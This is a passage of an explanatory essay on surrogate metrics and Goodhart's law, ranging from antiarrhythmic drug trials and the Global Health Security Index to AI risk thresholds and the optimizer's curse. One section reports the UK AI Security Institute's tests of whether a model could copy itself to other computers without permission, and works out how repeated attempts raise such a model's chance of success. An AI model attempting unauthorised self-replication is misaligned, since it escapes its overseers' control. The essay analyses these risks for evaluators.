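A high marker is more dangerous than a low one, and the drug lowers the average marker from 64 to 36, but expected deaths rise by about two-thirds. For 800 patients the marker falls from 60 to 20, which doesn't help them because both levels are equally safe. For another 100 it rises from 60 to 100, which multiplies their risk by 20. The drug affects deaths only through the marker, and there is no confounding. Even Prentice's criterion holds, because patients with the same marker level have the same risk on or off the drug. The average marker is misleading because nearly all of the preventable risk is at the high end of the scale.

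*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox. If high values of both the surrogate and the outcome are good, they are:

1. Within each group, patients with a higher surrogate tend to have better outcomes.
2. Whatever threshold we pick, at least as large a share of treated patients as of untreated patients is above it.
3. Among patients with the same surrogate, those on the treatment do at least as well as those off it.

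The drug in the table breaks the second condition because it puts more patients at the worst level. Researchers can check for this in any trial that measures the surrogate. The encainide and flecainide results suggest a failure of the third condition, which is harder to check because it requires outcomes for both groups, and a trial that uses a surrogate to avoid waiting for outcomes doesn't have them.

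Even a trial that records everything cannot show which patients the drug made better or worse, because no patient takes both the drug and the placebo at the same time. It shows only how the marker is distributed in each group. In *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) therefore consider a range of ways in which patients' results on and off the treatment could be linked, and credit the surrogate only with what it would explain under the least favourable one. If the data are compatible with the surrogate improving in patients whom the treatment harms, the credit shrinks towards zero. This caution also reduces the credit given to surrogates that are in fact good.

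### The causal form of Goodhart's law

Nobody cheated in CAST, though people often explain Goodhart's law with stories about cheating. The doctors wanted to save lives, measured the extra beats honestly and did suppress them. The trial is an example of what Manheim and Garrabrant call the causal form of the law.

Suppose corrosion at a chemical plant causes both small leaks and explosions. The leak count is a good warning sign, and replacing the corroded pipes will reduce both. If the maintenance team instead clamps each leak, the count will fall just as much, but the corrosion will continue and the risk of an explosion will stay the same. The clamps will also make the leak count a worse warning sign, because a badly corroded plant can now have a low count.

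If small leaks could themselves start an explosion, clamping them would help too. An analyst can't tell from the leak count whether they could, or whether the team replaced pipes or clamped leaks, and has to find out both separately.

### Comparing whole trials

When researchers study whether changing a surrogate changes the outcome, they can look for two kinds of association. *Individual-level association* means that patients with better surrogate values live longer within a single trial, as patients with fewer extra heartbeats did. *Trial-level association* means that across many trials, the treatments that improve the surrogate most also save the most lives.

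Only the trial-level comparison is about the effects of changing the surrogate. Each trial contributes one point to a graph, with the treatment's effect on the surrogate along one axis and its effect on the outcome along the other. Both effects come from comparing randomised groups, so differences between careful and careless patients, or between healthy and damaged hearts, can't produce them except by chance. The usual model is a straight line:

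effect on outcome = a + b × effect on surrogate + error

The slope b is the expected benefit per unit of improvement in the surrogate. The intercept a is the expected effect of a treatment that does not change the surrogate, and it should be close to zero if the surrogate captures everything the treatments do. For a good surrogate, the errors are small, so the points lie close to the line.

Trial-level association is not conclusive, because nobody randomly assigns treatments to trials. If the drugs that lower the surrogate most also have some other benefit, that benefit can produce the association even if lowering the surrogate does not help patients. The association is also specific to the treatments studied, so a line fitted to statin trials would have given the wrong prediction for hormone therapy.

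The German Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) has set numerical standards for this kind of evidence. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* (van de Weerdt, Duits and colleagues, 2026) describes them in a critique of prostate-cancer trials. IQWiG considers a surrogate highly reliable if the 95% confidence interval for the trial-level correlation lies entirely at or above 0.85, and invalid if the interval lies entirely at or below 0.70. In all other cases, the surrogate's validity remains unsettled.

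This standard is demanding because the whole confidence interval, not just the estimate, must lie above the threshold. By the usual formula for the confidence interval of a correlation, a surrogate with an estimated correlation of 0.95 would need about 15 trials to pass, and one with 0.90 would need about 85.

Blood pressure is among the best-supported surrogates. Drugs that lower it by quite different mechanisms, such as removing salt and water from the body or relaxing the blood vessels, have reduced strokes in randomised trials. Their shared effect on blood pressure is the natural explanation, because it is unlikely that each prevents strokes in its own unrelated way. Lauer still claims only that "many" drugs that lower blood pressure or cholesterol also reduce strokes, heart attacks or early deaths.

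### When trials seem to agree

Trial-level evidence can look much stronger than it is. Researchers can only estimate a treatment's true effects on the surrogate and the outcome from a limited number of patients. *Bias in Meta‐Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials* (Long, Roy and colleagues, 2026) shows that the errors in these estimates can create a trial-level association where none exists.

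Researchers have studied whether a fall in late-stage cancers can stand in for a fall in cancer deaths in trials of screening programmes. If screening does nothing but the screened group happens to have slightly fewer late-stage cancers, it will probably have slightly fewer deaths too, because late-stage cancers are the most likely to kill. In another trial, the screened group may by chance have slightly more of both. Plotted together, these trials show a correlation between late-stage cancers and deaths, even though none of the screening programmes had any effect.

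Long and colleagues simulated sets of ten trials, repeated each simulation 100 times, and fitted the line as some recent studies have. With a sound method, about 5% of sets would show a statistically significant link.

| True effect of screening | People per group | Average slope found | Sets with a significant link |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 0.93 | 94% |
| 12.5% fewer late-stage cancers, same deaths | 20,000 | 0.96 | 86% |
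| Varies between trials, with no true link | 20,000 | 0.46 | 17% |
| Varies between trials, with no true link | 100,000 | 0.12 | 7% |

The second row is the most worrying because the analysis usually validates the surrogate even though screening improves only the surrogate and saves no lives. Long and colleagues prove that the errors are correlated in this way whenever late-stage cancers are deadlier than early ones, so the result doesn't depend on the numbers they chose. Larger trials reduce the bias, as the last row shows. Weighting the trials by size would have made no difference here, because the simulated trials were all the same size.

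Long and colleagues then returned to four real trials of ovarian-cancer screening, in which earlier researchers had found a correlation of 0.99 and concluded that late-stage cancer might be a suitable surrogate. For two of the trials, the data were compatible with no effect on either late-stage cancers or deaths. A third was compatible with no effect on deaths, and the fourth had only 27 ovarian-cancer deaths. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation ran from 0.51 to 1.00, so the question would have stayed open under IQWiG's rule even without correcting for the bias. The four trials therefore provide little evidence either way on whether late-stage cancer is a good surrogate for ovarian screening. Long and colleagues recommend models that account for the uncertainty in each trial, though these often require individual patient data that researchers can't get.

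### Combining several measures

A single surrogate misses any effect that reaches the outcome by another route, so one remedy is to measure several routes at once. Economists face this problem when they want to know how a policy affects people's earnings decades later. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) combines short-term measures according to how well each predicts the long-term outcome.

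The method needs two sets of data. One is an experiment that records the treatment and the short-term measures but ends too soon to record the outcome. The other is a set of observations that records the short-term measures and the outcome, but not the treatment. The *surrogate index* is the outcome we would expect for a person, based on the second set, given that person's short-term measures and background. The estimated effect of the treatment is

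average index in the treated group − average index in the control group

Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by five points and reading scores by two. If each extra maths point is associated with a 0.4-point rise in the percentage of pupils who finish school, and each extra reading point with a 0.6-point rise, the estimated effect of smaller classes on that percentage is 5 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.6, or 3.2 percentage points.

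The index also shows the harm in the case where the marker fell from 64 to 36 while deaths rose. Replacing each patient's marker level with the risk of death associated with it gives an average risk of 2.9% without the drug and 4.8% with it.

Three assumptions must hold for the estimate to be right:

- *Unconfoundedness.* The experiment assigns the treatment at random, or as good as random once we adjust for people's backgrounds.
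- *Surrogacy.* Prentice's criterion holds for the short-term measures taken together.
- *Comparability.* People with the same short-term measures and background have the same expected outcome in both sets of data.

Adding measures makes surrogacy more plausible. A training programme might raise wages by improving maths, language and social skills, and a maths test alone would miss the other two. Athey and colleagues also describe a misleading advertisement that looks successful if a company counts only clicks, although the time visitors spend on the website will probably show that they weren't interested. No number of measures guarantees surrogacy, however. Small classes, for example, may raise earnings by building traits that no test in the data captures.

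Athey and colleagues tested the method on a California job-training experiment that followed people in four places for nine years. They set aside the long-term results from Riverside and tried to recover them from its short-term results, using the other three places to link the short term to the long term. Employment over the first six quarters was enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over the nine years. The standard error was also 35% smaller than with the real long-term data, a gain equivalent to more than doubling the number of participants. The error can be smaller because, if surrogacy holds, later changes in employment that happen for other reasons are only noise, and the index leaves them out.

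This success depended on having long-term results to compare with. The method is designed for two incomplete sets of data, and researchers who have only those cannot test its three assumptions. An index built from untreated heart-attack survivors would have predicted that encainide saves lives, and the short-term data might not have revealed the mistake. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a library of indices that have already matched long-term results in several studies. They argue that if six quarters of employment data have predicted the long-term results of many training programmes, researchers can reasonably trust such data for the next one.

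### Catastrophes without trials

VanderWeele's three causes of the paradox apply to a leak count as well as to a heartbeat. A new sealant might stop leaks but also jam the relief valves, which would be an opposing direct effect. Plants with few leaks might be safer only because they have better managers, in which case the association would be confounded. Transitivity would fail if a new procedure stopped hundreds of drips from water pipes but caused a few more leaks from the high-pressure gas line. An engineer can look for all three before any explosion by inspecting the plant and studying its plan.

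Anyone who uses minor accidents to predict a catastrophe makes an assumption similar to comparability, which is that the relationship seen in small events also holds in very large ones, where there may be no data.

Catastrophes are too rare for the repeated trials that medicine uses to validate proxies. In CAST, 89 patients in the encainide and flecainide comparison died. If reactors suffered core damage at the NRC's limit of once in 10,000 reactor-years, a trial would need 890,000 reactor-years to record as many accidents, or about 2,000 years with the world's 440 or so reactors. That trial would provide one data point, and IQWiG's standard would require at least a dozen or so more.

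Randomised trials can still test a metric against the more frequent stages of a chain. A health agency could randomly assign laboratories to a new training course and count accidental infections. If trained staff scored higher on a safety test and had fewer infections, that would be some evidence for the test. The trial would not show whether fewer infections would mean fewer pandemics, because that depends on which infections the training prevents. For the later stages, the agency would need methods that don't depend on repeated outcomes.

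CAST exposed the harm because it had a placebo group. Doctors expected some of these patients to die, so they had no reason to blame encainide when a patient taking it died. A government that lowers its risk metric with a policy that makes catastrophe more likely has no otherwise identical country without the policy to compare itself with.

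## From a test score or index to a probability

Before an indicator such as a preparedness index or a test score can enter the product formula, someone has to convert it into a stage probability. The conversion has four steps:

1. State what the number measures, and under what conditions.
2. Name the stage it is meant to inform.
3. List what else that stage requires.
4. Estimate the stage's probability at each value of the number, from data if there are any and otherwise from judgement.

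Suppose an AI model's score on a biology test is used to estimate the chance that a novice completes a difficult laboratory project. Without the model, 20% of novices know what to do, 10% of those have the manual skill to do it, and 50% of those obtain the materials, so 1% succeed. If the model's help raises the first figure to 80%, the success rate rises to 4%. Even a perfect model, which raised the first figure to 100%, would bring the success rate only to 5%, because novices would still need the skill and the materials. Better training videos that doubled the second figure would double the success rate without changing the test score.

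People often stop after the second step. They know that a score is related to a stage, and they assume that the probability rises (or falls) in proportion to the score.

### How the Global Health Security Index works

The Global Health Security Index is the best-known attempt to score countries on their readiness for an epidemic. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security developed it with the Economist Intelligence Unit and published the first edition in October 2019, a few weeks before the first known cases of COVID-19. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) describes how it is built. Assessors answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries. They combine the answers in stages into 85 sub-indicators, 34 indicators, six categories and finally a score from 0 to 100.

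The categories are prevention, detection and reporting, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment", which includes political stability and the quality of government. The average country scored 40.2 in 2019, and the United States came first with 83.5.

Prevention affects whether an outbreak starts, detection and response affect whether it spreads, and the health system affects how many of the infected die. Averaging these categories discards the information about how they combine, so a country can be better or worse protected than another with the same average. Suppose an index had only two components, which work or fail independently, and each score was the percentage of outbreaks in which that component works. Country A scores 50 on both, while country B scores 90 on one and 10 on the other, so both average 50. If stopping an outbreak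 takes both components, as with detecting it and then responding, A stops 25% of outbreaks and B stops 9%. If either component is enough, A stops 75% and B stops 91%.

### The first comparisons with COVID-19

Within months of the Index's first edition, researchers could compare its scores with a real pandemic, and it appeared to do badly. Haider and colleagues found that countries with higher scores had more recorded COVID-19 deaths per million people by July 2020, with a correlation of 0.31. After they adjusted for other factors, the score did not significantly predict deaths. The share of people aged 65 and over did, with each extra percentage point associated with a death rate about 10% higher.

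The scores did little better at predicting detection. By 20 February 2020, 26 countries had reported cases imported from China. How early each country found its first case depended mainly on how many infected air passengers had probably arrived, and knowing its Index score improved the prediction little.

*The Inequality–Pandemic Cycle*, an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, argues that economic inequality, unlike preparedness measures, predicts pandemic outcomes. It points out that the United States ranked highest for preparedness but had a COVID-19 death rate more than twice the global average, and that lower-ranked Vietnam, Uruguay and Norway fared better.

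Using recorded deaths per million as the outcome caused two problems. First, a country needs tests, doctors and a working registry to record a COVID-19 death, and countries score points on the Index for having much of this. Suppose a well-prepared country loses 1,000 people per million and records 95% of the deaths, while a badly prepared one loses 1,500 and records 10%. The official figures are then 950 and 150, so better preparedness appears to go with more deaths. Second, COVID-19 was far more dangerous to the old, and rich countries, which tend to score well, also tend to have older populations.

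Whether the Index's scores appeared to predict death rates also depended on the date of the comparison. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked only at the larger European Union countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52), the opposite of what a valid index would show. By the end of 2020 the correlation had disappeared, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, with higher scores going with lower death rates.

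### What changed after adjustment

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct both problems for 183 countries. They replaced recorded COVID-19 deaths with excess deaths, which are deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times. They used estimates for 2020 and 2021 from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in Seattle. Then they adjusted for age with a ratio:

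comparative mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ deaths expected if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the American rate

When excess deaths were used instead, the correlation was weak and in the wrong direction (0.11), with higher-scoring countries having slightly more deaths. Adjusting for age changed it to −0.39, which is in the expected direction. After a further adjustment for national income, a score five points higher on the Index was associated with a mortality ratio 0.21 lower (95% interval 0.06 to 0.37). A ten-point difference therefore corresponds to a bit less than a quarter of the world average ratio of 1.79. The main analysis used the 2021 edition of the Index, which assessors could have scored with the pandemic in mind, but the 2019 edition gave nearly identical results.

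*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* shows the same shift in stages. When only recorded deaths were counted, a score ten points higher on the Index was associated with a 3% higher death rate 300 days after a country's first case. Correcting for unrecorded deaths changed this to a 7% lower death rate, and correcting for age as well changed it to a 10% lower one. Only the last of these estimates is anywhere near statistical significance.

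The early verdict was at least premature, but the later one is weaker than it looks because it depends on whose estimates of excess deaths one uses. When Ledesma and colleagues repeated the analysis with figures from the World Health Organization and *The Economist*, the relationship disappeared. They note that those two models rely more on reported COVID-19 deaths, which would bring back some of the original bias. That defence is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the IHME figures are right. Many poor countries have no complete death records, so all three sources use models to estimate the missing deaths, and a model that assumes higher mortality where health systems are weak will tend to produce higher estimates there. Some of the researchers also work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, according to the GHS Index project's own summary of the study.

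Even on the favourable figures, the score accounts for only about 15% of the variation between countries. The United States illustrates how much the score leaves out, since 40 of the 57 high-income countries in the study did better on the adjusted measure.

### Islands

Boyd, Baker and Wilson found much of the missing explanation by analysing islands separately. *The Global Health Security Index*, their briefing on a study they published in 2025, covers 47 island and 142 non-island jurisdictions and uses the 2019 scores. Among non-islands, higher scores were associated with lower age-adjusted excess mortality, even after controlling for income and corruption. For a non-island with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people, scoring ten points higher predicted 26.7 fewer deaths per 100,000. Islands showed no meaningful relationship between score and mortality. They averaged 59 excess deaths per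 100,000, compared with 193 for non-islands.

The likely reason is that many islands closed their borders and kept the virus out. Hospitals and contact tracers matter much less when hardly anyone is infected, and the Index mostly measures these later barriers. The third step of the conversion is needed because the same score implies different probabilities depending on what other barriers are in place.

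### Would raising the score save lives?

All of these studies ask whether the Index predicts deaths. A health minister wants to know whether spending money to raise the score would prevent them, and a comparison between countries can't settle that. In the analysis by Ledesma and colleagues, the single item most strongly correlated with lower mortality was government effectiveness (−0.60), well ahead of the Index as a whole. Emergency response operations, which a minister could actually buy, had a correlation of about −0.03. Competent governments may simply have both higher scores and fewer deaths, as careful households had both smoke alarms and fewer fires. Ledesma and colleagues write that preparedness efforts "are effective in reducing mortality", which goes further than their method allows, since income is the only such difference their main model adjusts for. (Their data are no kinder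 to the rival theory. The Index's own inequality measure had a correlation of just −0.17.)

*Countries' progress towards Global Health Security (GHS) increased health systems resilience* (Headley, Kim and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the causal question. It uses a difference-in-difference design, which removes fixed differences between countries by comparing changes over time between groups instead of levels at one moment. According to Boyd and colleagues, the study found that higher scores prevented declines in childhood vaccination between 2020 and 2022. That is encouraging, although vaccination coverage is itself an intermediate metric.

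Even if the effect is causal, and ten more points cut deaths by 26.7% in any pandemic, the change in total risk depends on how quickly pandemics become rarer as they get worse. Suppose the catastrophe is a pandemic that kills more than a stated share of a country's people. With the better score, a pandemic would have to be about 1.36 times as severe to exceed that share. If doubling the severity halves the chance of a pandemic at least that bad, the catastrophe becomes about 27% less likely. If doubling the severity cuts the chance by only 30%, the catastrophe becomes about 15% less likely.

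The phrase "in any pandemic" is the weak point, because the studies cover nearly every country but only one virus. A disease that mainly killed children would need a different age adjustment and might change the ranking of countries. One that killed a tenth of the people it infected might overwhelm even the best hospitals, and hospital scores would then be a poor guide to the outcome that matters most.

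### Compute, capability and risk

Companies that build the most advanced AI models face the same conversion problem, but they have nothing comparable to the data on 183 countries. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that a company or regulator might use to decide when a model needs extra safeguards. *Training compute* is the amount of calculation used to train the model. *Capabilities* are what the model can do, as measured by tests. *Risk* is the likelihood and severity of harm. The quantities that are easier to measure are further from what people care about, with compute the easiest to measure and risk the hardest.

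Regulators based their first thresholds on training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). A 2023 American executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶.

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast. Small models regularly outperform larger, older ones, and developers can improve a model after its main training run with little additional compute. She concluded that compute thresholds, as governments had implemented them, were shortsighted and unlikely to reduce risk.

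As an illustration of her point about change, if better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability each year, a capability that takes 10²⁵ operations today will take about an eighth of that in three years. A developer could then reach it well below the European threshold. If the threshold stayed the same, a model trained with that much compute would be much more capable than one trained with it today.

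Koessler and colleagues agree that compute is a "very imperfect proxy", and they would not use it to decide whether a company may release a model. They defend it as a first filter, because a regulator can know a model's compute before training ends and before anyone can test it. The disagreement is therefore narrower than it seems. A first filter can flag many harmless models, since closer tests will clear them, but it must not miss many dangerous ones. If Hooker is right, such misses will become more common. Regularly revising the threshold would help with steady improvements in efficiency, but much less with a sudden one.

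### Working backwards from an acceptable risk

Developers mostly rely on *capability thresholds*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that lists certain abilities, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon, and commits the company to stronger safeguards once a model has them. Koessler and colleagues noticed that companies seemed to choose these thresholds by asking whether a capability *could* lead to large-scale harm, with much less attention to how likely that was.

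They propose that a company work backwards from a *risk threshold*, such as a limit on how much a model may raise the yearly chance of a successful attack. The company then builds a *risk model*, which maps the routes from a capability to the harm. It uses this to work out the capability at which the risk would pass the limit, and which safeguards would bring the risk back down. That capability becomes the threshold for everyday decisions, because tests of capability are more reliable than estimates of risk. The NRC did much the same when it derived limits on core damage from its health objectives.

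Take a company that will accept a rise of at most 0.01 percentage points a year in the chance of a catastrophic attack. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that someone attempts one with the model's help, and a 20% chance that an attempt which succeeds in the laboratory goes on to cause the catastrophe. Then

rise in yearly risk = 10% × rise in laboratory success × 20%

and the limit allows laboratory success to rise by half a percentage point. The capability threshold should sit at the test score where the model would help that much. But if the chance of an attempt is 1% instead of 10%, the limit allows a rise of five points. The threshold moves tenfold because of a guess about the intentions of strangers, which no test of the model can improve. Access matters as well. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) complains that existing thresholds have little to do with who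 may obtain a dangerous capability, and that is one of the things on which the chance of an attempt depends.

Koessler and colleagues recognize that such inputs are uncertain. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them. They therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, at least until the estimates improve.

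Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors to estimate separate events in the chain, to stop companies from producing conveniently low estimates. This makes the overall estimate harder to manipulate, but each assessor would have to assume that the earlier events had occurred and consider what kind of attacker gets that far. Otherwise, multiplying the estimates would give the wrong probability, as it did in the virus example.

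The other is the baseline. They would usually measure the increase in risk that a model causes, but they admit it is unclear what to compare it with. If five equally capable models on the market together raise the yearly risk by 0.05 percentage points, each developer can truthfully report that withdrawing its own model would change almost nothing. All five then pass a test of *marginal risk* despite the combined increase.

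### What the frameworks contain

By 2025, few developers had taken even the first step of stating how much risk they would accept. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They wanted each company to state the most risk it would accept, and then to pair a measure of danger with a measure of protection, so that a model reaching a given score would trigger safeguards of a given strength. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in a way that anyone could check.

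Without that first number, an outsider can see whether a company has kept to its capability threshold but not whether the threshold is set at the right level. Overall marks ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. These marks are also an index. They reflect what companies have written down rather than what they do, and nobody has shown that a company with a mark of 34% is less likely to cause a catastrophe than one with 8%.

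### From benchmark scores to step probabilities

SaferAI, the French non-profit behind that assessment, has tried to supply the missing conversion. Its 2025 pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, gave experts information from Cybench, a set of problems from hacking competitions, and asked them for probabilities. A larger report later that year, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of different kinds of cyberattack. Each splits an attack into steps and uses the judgement of experts (and of AI models imitating experts) to estimate how a given benchmark score would change its inputs. A computer then draws values from the estimated ranges thousands of times to produce a range for the result.

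In outline, the calculation is

expected harm = attackers × attacks per attacker × probability of success × harm per success

Suppose experts think that AI raises these four factors by 20%, 30%, 50% and 10%. None of these increases is dramatic, but together they multiply the expected harm by about 2.6. Errors in the estimates multiply too. If every multiplier is 25% too high, the true figure is about 1.05, which is almost no effect. If every multiplier should be 25% higher, the true figure is about 6.3.

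Such a model is valuable because it makes people write down their assumptions, so a critic can dispute the third factor without disputing the rest. But the crucial step, from a benchmark score to a probability of success, still relies on judgement, and how far to trust expert forecasts of this kind is a separate question. Measuring the effect would be much better.

### A trial with novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did so for laboratory biology in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together stand in for the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half had the internet without AI, and the other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google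 DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, the main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. One might have expected a large effect, because AI models were already beating experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting.

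Other results favored the AI group. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Using a statistical model they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times as high with AI, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

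The trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI, so its main result doesn't show that AI doesn't help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the tasks were far harder than expected. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

The trial also doesn't show that a model had crossed a capability threshold. The interval for the main outcome runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of nearly eleven. The company in the earlier example could accept a rise of half a point, or of five points if attempts are rarer, both well inside that interval. A trial would need about 30,000 people in each group to reliably detect a half-point rise from 6.6%. Direct measurement can therefore rule out very large effects on a stage,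 and this trial did make a fourfold improvement on a typical task look unlikely, but direct measurement can't detect the small effects that might matter when the harm is enormous.

The trial also suggests why the written tests were a poor guide. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. The AI models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not know enough to notice. People who used AI more did no better at cell culture than people who used it less. These results fit a stage in which knowledge is only one of several obstacles, though Hong and colleagues add that more practised users might have got more out of the same models.

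Three things limit what the result means for catastrophe. First, participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, so the trial covers only part of the stage. Second, it measures the average novice, whereas the risk probably comes from the few people who would have nearly succeeded anyway. Third, participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 arriving only in the last weeks, and developers have released much stronger models since. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate. A company that cited the trial in late 2026 as evidence about its newest model would be assuming that the relationship between scores and success had stayed the same while scores rose.

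### When every part improves and the whole does not

A model can also score highly on the parts of a task and still fail at the whole. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has studied whether an AI system could copy itself to other computers without permission. It splits this into smaller tasks and tests them separately in controlled conditions. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute found that scores on these tasks had risen steeply, but judged that a model would be unlikely to succeed in the real world.

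A model can have a high average score on the parts of a project and still be unlikely to complete the whole project. Suppose a project has five necessary parts. If a model completes four of them 95% of the time and the fifth 2% of the time, its average score is 76%, but its chance of completing all five in a single attempt is 1.6%. Progress on the four easy parts would raise the average a little and barely change the chance of completing the project. Progress on the fifth part, from 2% to 50%, would raise the average only to 86%, but it would raise the chance of completing the project to 41%.

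Real conditions add obstacles that a controlled test leaves out, such as people who notice and intervene. But they also allow repeated attempts, which raise the chance of at least one success. A model with a 1.6% chance per attempt would succeed at least once in 100 independent attempts about 80% of the time. An evaluator who wants to know how close a model is to completing the whole task should therefore report the score on the hardest part separately, along with how many attempts the model is likely to get.

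## What selecting on a metric does to its meaning

If an engineer tests a hundred reactor designs and picks the one with the best result, that result probably overstates the design's safety, because a lucky error helps a design reach the top of the list. This happens even if nobody cheats and the test is unbiased for any single design. It is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, and in simple cases we can calculate the size of the effect.

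Let G be a design's true safety, M its measured safety and ξ (the Greek letter xi) the discrepancy between them:

M = G + ξ

We measure safety on a logarithmic scale, where zero is the typical design and each extra point means an accident is ten times less likely. We assume that G and ξ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. We want to know E[G | M = m], the average true safety of designs that score m.

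To find it, write G as a multiple of the score plus a remainder, G = bM + R, and choose b so that R is uncorrelated with M. This requires b to be the covariance of G and M divided by the variance of M. Since ξ is independent of G, the covariance is just Var(G), and the variance of M is Var(G) + Var(ξ). With normal distributions, R is then independent of M, so its average is zero whatever the score. Therefore

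E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) ÷ (Var(G) + Var(ξ))

The fraction is less than one if there is any error, so we should expect a design with a good score to be less safe than it looks.

### The best of a hundred designs

Suppose true safety and the estimation error each have a standard deviation of half a power of ten. The fraction is then one half. Among 100 designs, the best score will average about 1.77, so that design appears about 60 times safer than the typical one. Its expected true safety is half of 1.77, or about 0.89, which makes it about 8 times safer. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of designs, with all figures relative to the typical design.

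| Designs compared | Best-looking design appears | Best-looking design really is | Safest design really is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 times safer | 3.5 times safer | 6 times safer |
| 100 | 60 times safer | 8 times safer | 18 times safer |
| 10,000 | 530 times safer | 23 times safer | 84 times safer |
| 1,000,000 | 2,700 times safer | 50 times safer | 270 times safer |

In every row, a wider search by the metric finds a safer design. But as the search widens, the factor by which the metric overstates the chosen design's safety grows from about 3 to about 50. The figures in the third column are central estimates. With 100 designs, there is a 90% chance that the chosen one is between 2 and 29 times safer than the typical design, and less than a 1% chance that it is as safe as the metric suggests.

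Selection also makes the score less informative about the designs that remain. The correlation between score and true safety is 0.71 across all designs, 0.38 among the top 10% by score, and 0.30 among the top 1%. Selection narrows the spread of the scores much more than the spread of the errors, so a slightly higher score is only weak evidence that one remaining design is safer than another.

If a regulator licenses any design that appears at least ten times safer than the typical one, a design that just passes is actually about 3 times safer on average and has an 8% chance of truly meeting the standard.

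### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call this disappointment the *optimizer's curse*, a name James Smith and Robert Winkler gave it in 2006. Even when the estimates of several options' values are unbiased, the option with the highest estimate should be expected to fall short of it. A second test of the winning design, with new errors, would on average show it to be 8 times safer rather than 60.

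When every option has the same amount of error, the correction lowers all the estimates by the same proportion and leaves the ranking unchanged. When the errors differ, the correction can change which option is best, and a committee that compares raw scores will tend to choose the option it knows least about. For example, the error might have a standard deviation of 0.2 for a conventional design with a long record and 1 for a novel design. If the conventional design appears 10 times safer than the typical one and the novel design appears 32 times safer, the correction reduces these figures to about 7 and 2.

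Lists of dangers have the same problem. If an analyst estimates the probabilities of many threats and ranks them, the top estimate is more likely than the others to be too high, and the most speculative threats are the most likely to end up there. The right correction depends on how much the true probabilities vary compared with the errors in the estimates. For human extinction, nobody has a record from which to measure either, so a reasonable correction could be slight or several powers of ten. Errors that raise every estimate together, such as general pessimism, don't affect the ranking or add to this problem, but they still make the estimates wrong.

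### Why independent errors cannot make things worse than chance

In all these examples, the selected designs are less safe than their scores suggest, but selecting on the metric does no harm. To see why it is harmless more generally, suppose the errors are independent of true safety, whatever their distribution, and someone picks at random from the designs that score above some cut-off. A safer design needs less luck to clear the cut-off, so it is at least as likely to pass as a more dangerous one. The designs that pass are therefore at least as safe on average as the whole list.

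If selecting on a metric gives worse results than choosing at random, the metric's errors must depend on the goal in some way. Errors that are independent of the goal can still cancel most of the benefit of selection, depending on how often very large errors occur.

### Light and heavy tails

A distribution has a *light tail* if extreme values become rare very quickly. With a normal distribution, an error of more than six standard deviations is over a million times rarer than one of more than three. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, extreme values become rare much more slowly. Under a power law, for example, doubling the size of an error might make it only eight times rarer, no matter how large it already is.

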